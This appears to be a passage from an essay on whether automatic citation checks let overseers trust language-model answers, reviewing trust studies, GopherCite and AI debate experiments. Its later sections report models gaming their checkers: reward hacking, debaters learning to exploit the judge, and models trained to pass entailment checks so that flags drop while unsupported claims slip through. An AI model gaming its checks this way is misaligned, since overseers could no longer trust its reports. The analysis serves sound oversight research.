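If the premises hold, an overseer has good reason to trust an answer that passes the entailment check, and a developer can safely use it as a reward. Some overseers also want to conclude that the model gave its answer *because of* the cited sources, so that they can predict what it will do in other cases. This conclusion requires a further premise, causal reliance.

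### Why not leave the checking to readers?

Automatic checks matter partly because people seldom open the sources themselves. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put questions to a website that returned ChatGPT's answers with zero, one or five numbered citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random pages from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one. The study counted holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address as checking it, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent).

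According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the detailed results are less clear. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and those who checked the random citations trusted the answer no more than one with no citations. Anyone who didn't check saw the same small citation number in both cases, so the lower ratings must come from the 42 percent of participants who checked at least once, or from chance.

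A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that bad citations can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of Americans. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or invented. The effect on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics.

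In a much smaller study, Ouyang and Narechania (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22 percent and a click rate of about 12 percent. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users in *When Should I Trust This?*. About 95 percent said they verify chatbot answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always do. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time.

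Experts don't reliably check citations either. According to *GhostCite* (2026), 77 percent of 30 surveyed peer reviewers do not thoroughly check references. Some of the reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) didn't know how to check them because they had found no guidance.

### From checking existence to checking meaning

Publishers already give reviewers software that checks citations, but it mainly confirms that a cited work exists and has a valid identifier. Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, proposes that publishers also run AI agents that compare each citing sentence with the content of its source. Authors would submit a "citation report" giving the reason for each reference in a sentence or two. Ansorge wrote a minimal report for the article's own 28 references in about two hours.

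The reports would state what each citation is for, which a checker must otherwise infer. Ansorge concedes that authors under pressure might have a chatbot invent the reasons, which would be post-rationalisation by the author.

Ansorge's main example, a published passage about "virtual water" (the water used to make a product), shows a limit of the proposal. Several of the passage's seven citations credit recent papers with ideas that J. A. Allan and A. Hoekstra had introduced years earlier. An entailment checker would probably pass such a citation, because a recent paper that explains virtual water does support a sentence explaining it. Finding the mistake requires knowing the history of the field.

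This is a proposal, and Ansorge gives no error rates. Google's Gemini model did well on a few individual citations but failed when asked to assess a whole manuscript.

### Reading the whole source (premise 1)

Software can guarantee that a quotation is real. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a model from the AI company DeepMind that searched the web and backed each answer with a quotation. While the model wrote a quotation, the software let it produce only text from the retrieved page, so it could not invent a quotation, though it could still choose a bad one.

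Even a real quotation gives only part of a source. During training, a second model scored GopherCite's answers using only the quotation GopherCite had chosen as evidence. The researchers wanted the model to judge from the same evidence as their human raters, so neither the model nor the raters could have detected a retraction of the claim in the next sentence on the page.

Many sources are also behind paywalls. Ansorge points out that ordinary chatbots can't open most journal articles, which is one reason to have publishers run the checks. Limited access and reliance on excerpts are practical problems, so this premise is probably the easiest of the five to satisfy. An overseer can require the full document and count a missing one as "not checked" rather than as a pass or a fail.

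### Tracking support (premise 2)

An imperfect checker can still be useful. For example, the scores from GopherCite's scoring model evidently carried information about which answers people would accept. Human raters found 80 percent of GopherCite's answers to short factual questions both supported by the quotation and plausible as a reply. When the system declined to answer the 30 percent of questions with the lowest scores, the figure for the remaining answers rose above 90 percent. For questions that called for an explanation, it rose from 67 to more than 80 percent.

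The main objection is that different checkers flag different citations in the same answers. Language-model judges can also respond to things unrelated to the evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that its judges favoured longer arguments. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision when two answers swapped places, while remaining more than 98 percent confident. These judges are now old and were choosing between answers rather than checking citations, but a newer judge could have similar faults.

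The best reply is that an overseer can measure the checker's errors on the kind of text being checked and allow for them. The premise then holds only for that checker and that kind of text, but that may be all the overseer needs.

### From support to truth (premise 3)

Most people who write reference works, news reports and scientific papers try to get things right, so a claim supported by such a source is usually more likely to be true than an unsupported one. But web sources also include satire, fiction and advertising. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted text about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Human raters marked both answers as supported.

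Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out false answers. Menick and colleagues had people rate the same set of GopherCite's answers twice. Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3 percent of the answers supported and plausible. When raters instead compared the answers, without quotations, to a list of correct and incorrect answers, they judged 22.4 percent true. Even if every true answer was also a supported one, only about 38 percent of the supported answers were true.

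That figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA's questions are meant to be misleading. The totals show that many answers can be supported by their cited evidence even when few are true, but they don't show whether the supported answers were true more often than the unsupported ones.

Menick and colleagues suggest that requiring a quotation made some of the model's answers worse. Few pages explain that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that has to quote something will find the slogan more easily than a denial. The model did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because articles have debunked the myth that it is only 10 percent.

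One reply is to restrict the model to trustworthy sources, and scoring each source's suitability separately would also help. Menick and colleagues doubt that a fixed list of approved sources would be enough, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject. Restricting sources works better for a hospital that limits a model to its own guidelines than for a company whose model searches the whole web.

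### From single claims to whole answers (premise 4)

If every claim in an answer is true, the claims are also true together, which is a good reason to check them one at a time. But when each claim is only probably true, it can be unlikely that all of them are true. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36 percent.

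An answer also has to address the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that statement. The raters marked the claim as supported but the answer as implausible, because it did not explain why.

The more serious objection is that an answer can mislead by leaving things out. Menick and colleagues warn that one study may look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Checking each claim against its own source doesn't reveal this kind of omission, just as it doesn't reveal citation bias in scientific papers.

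### Experiments with verified quotations

Research on AI debate gives some idea of how much harm such omissions do. In a debate, two people or AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less picks one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters had the text and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

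Michael and colleagues recruited people as debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Experiment | Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | not given | 74% | 84% |
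| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The mark on a quotation guaranteed only that the words appeared in the story. A debater could quote a character who was lying, or stop just before a sentence that changed the meaning. The mark also didn't cover the debater's own argument about what the quotation showed.

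Even this limited guarantee helped. In a further test with a language model as the judge, Khan and colleagues let debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with only quotations and lowest with only arguments. Without genuine quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story.

Verification did much less to prevent omissions. Michael and colleagues traced 52 percent of the errors that judges made with a single human adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the most common error with AI advisers was the judge failing to get the key quotations out of an adviser defending the wrong answer.

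An opponent has a motive to find the missing passage, which is probably a large part of why debate worked better. That motive is also the best reply to the objection about omissions. But it helps only if the opponent finds the passage, and in 46 percent of the judges' errors in human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is normally in the same position as the judge with a single adviser. Real chatbots don't argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so the accuracy figures don't apply to them, but their users, like that judge, have no opposing adviser to point out what was omitted.

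Later results with debate have been mixed. Michael and colleagues themselves found no advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4 argued. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) again marked quotations that exactly matched the text, but also included tasks in which the debaters had no more text than the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues report that debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone when the debaters had no extra information.

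Carro and colleagues then ran their own test without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, too few to rule out that the judges were still no better than guessing after the debate. With language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

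The large gains in the earlier experiments therefore seem to depend on the debaters having a text that the judge can't see, and on the judge being able to trust quotes from it. Citation checking often resembles this, because the source exists but the overseer hasn't read it. But a debate about a short story involves one text of known length, whereas the missing evidence for a citation could be anywhere on the web.

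### Training and selection (premise 5)

A score can remain useful even when it is used to select answers. Human raters judged 50 percent of GopherCite's answers to factual questions supported and plausible when it wrote one answer per question, and 80 percent when it wrote 64 and the scoring model picked the highest-scoring one. Because people made these judgements, the improvement was not just in the model's own scores.

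On questions that needed explanations, however, the version of GopherCite trained with rewards gave less plausible answers as the scoring model had more candidates to choose from. Later experiments that trained models directly on an entailment reward had worse effects, with models learning to copy their sources or say almost nothing.

Khan and colleagues had models write several arguments and chose the one that another model rated most persuasive. With a single adviser, this made the judges less accurate, because it helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. But in debates it made the judges more accurate, because it gave the debater with the right answer a bigger advantage.

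An entailment checker alone is closer to the judge with a single adviser, because nobody has an incentive to expose a weak citation that it passes. Adding an opponent may also help during training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another study, debate training made models better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

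More capable models may be harder to oversee even when an opponent argues against them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the system being overseen grew stronger.

This is the weakest of the five premises. To rely on it, a developer would have to show that it holds for a particular model after training, using human readers or a checker that played no part in training.

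### Drawing conclusions about a model's reasons

All five premises could be true of a model that never uses the sources it cites, because none of them is about how the model arrived at its answer.

Debate shows how much the two uses can differ. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so its quotations can't have been its reason for choosing that answer. Judges still learned a great deal from the quotations. For someone who wants to know which answer is right, it doesn't matter that the debater would have looked for different quotations if assigned the other side.

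To someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour, it matters a great deal whether the quotation reflects why the model made the claim. Menick and colleagues say that their method for GopherCite does not try to ensure this. GopherCite wrote its answer before the quotation. The retrieved pages were in its input from the start, so they may well have influenced the answer, but the quotation doesn't show that they did.

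Users may not distinguish between a source that supports an answer and a source that the answer was based on. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link makes it seem "like they actually went in and did research". That is a belief about what caused the answer, and the link passing an entailment check is not evidence for that belief.

### Does a failed check tell more than a passed one?

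An overseer can draw a conclusion from a failed check with fewer premises than from a pass. If the checker had the full source and its verdict is right, the source doesn't support the claim, and the overseer knows that something is wrong with the citation. The overseer needs the other premises as well to trust the whole answer after a pass. But a failed check establishes less, since a claim with a bad citation may still be true.

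The comparison also depends on the checker's error rates. Let *r* be the share of supported claims that it accepts and *s* the share of unsupported claims that it flags. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is supported by *r* / (1 − *s*), and a fail multiplies the odds that it is unsupported by *s* / (1 − *r*). If the checker does better than chance, the second factor is larger exactly when *r* is larger than *s*. A failed check is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one if the checker is lenient, and weaker evidence if it is strict.

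The three checkers that Goo and colleagues tested on scientific claims illustrate this.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted (*r*) | Unsupported claims flagged (*s*) | Effect of a pass on the odds of support | Effect of a fail on the odds of no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 0.90 | 0.54 | × 2.0 | × 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | × 5.8 | × 1.7 |
| DeBERTa | 0.25 | 0.97 | × 8.3 | × 1.3 |

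These numbers measure how much a verdict should change the overseer's confidence in a citation. The overseer's final confidence also depends on how many of the model's citations are good. If 90 percent are good, as in the earlier example, only 38 percent of AttrScore's flags are right, compared with about 95 percent of its passes. The overseer can therefore trust a pass more than a flag, but mostly because the model's citations were usually good to begin with.

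Training a model to pass the check makes passes less informative. For example, a checker might initially be right about 90 percent of supported claims and 90 percent of unsupported ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a claim is supported by 9, and a fail multiplies the odds that it is unsupported by 9. After training, the model words its supported claims so that 99 percent pass, but 80 percent of its remaining unsupported claims pass too. A pass now multiplies the odds of support by only about 1.2, while a fail multiplies the odds of no support by 20.

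An overseer would have few such failures to act on. If 100 of every 1,000 claims were still unsupported, the checker would flag 29 claims, 20 of them correctly. The other 80 unsupported claims would be among the 971 that passed. An overseer who looked only at the falling number of flags would think the citations had improved.

Ansorge suggests saving reviewers' time by letting them inspect only citations that score below a threshold. This is a sensible way to find errors, but reviewers would also have to read a small random sample of the citations that passed to estimate how many errors the checker missed.
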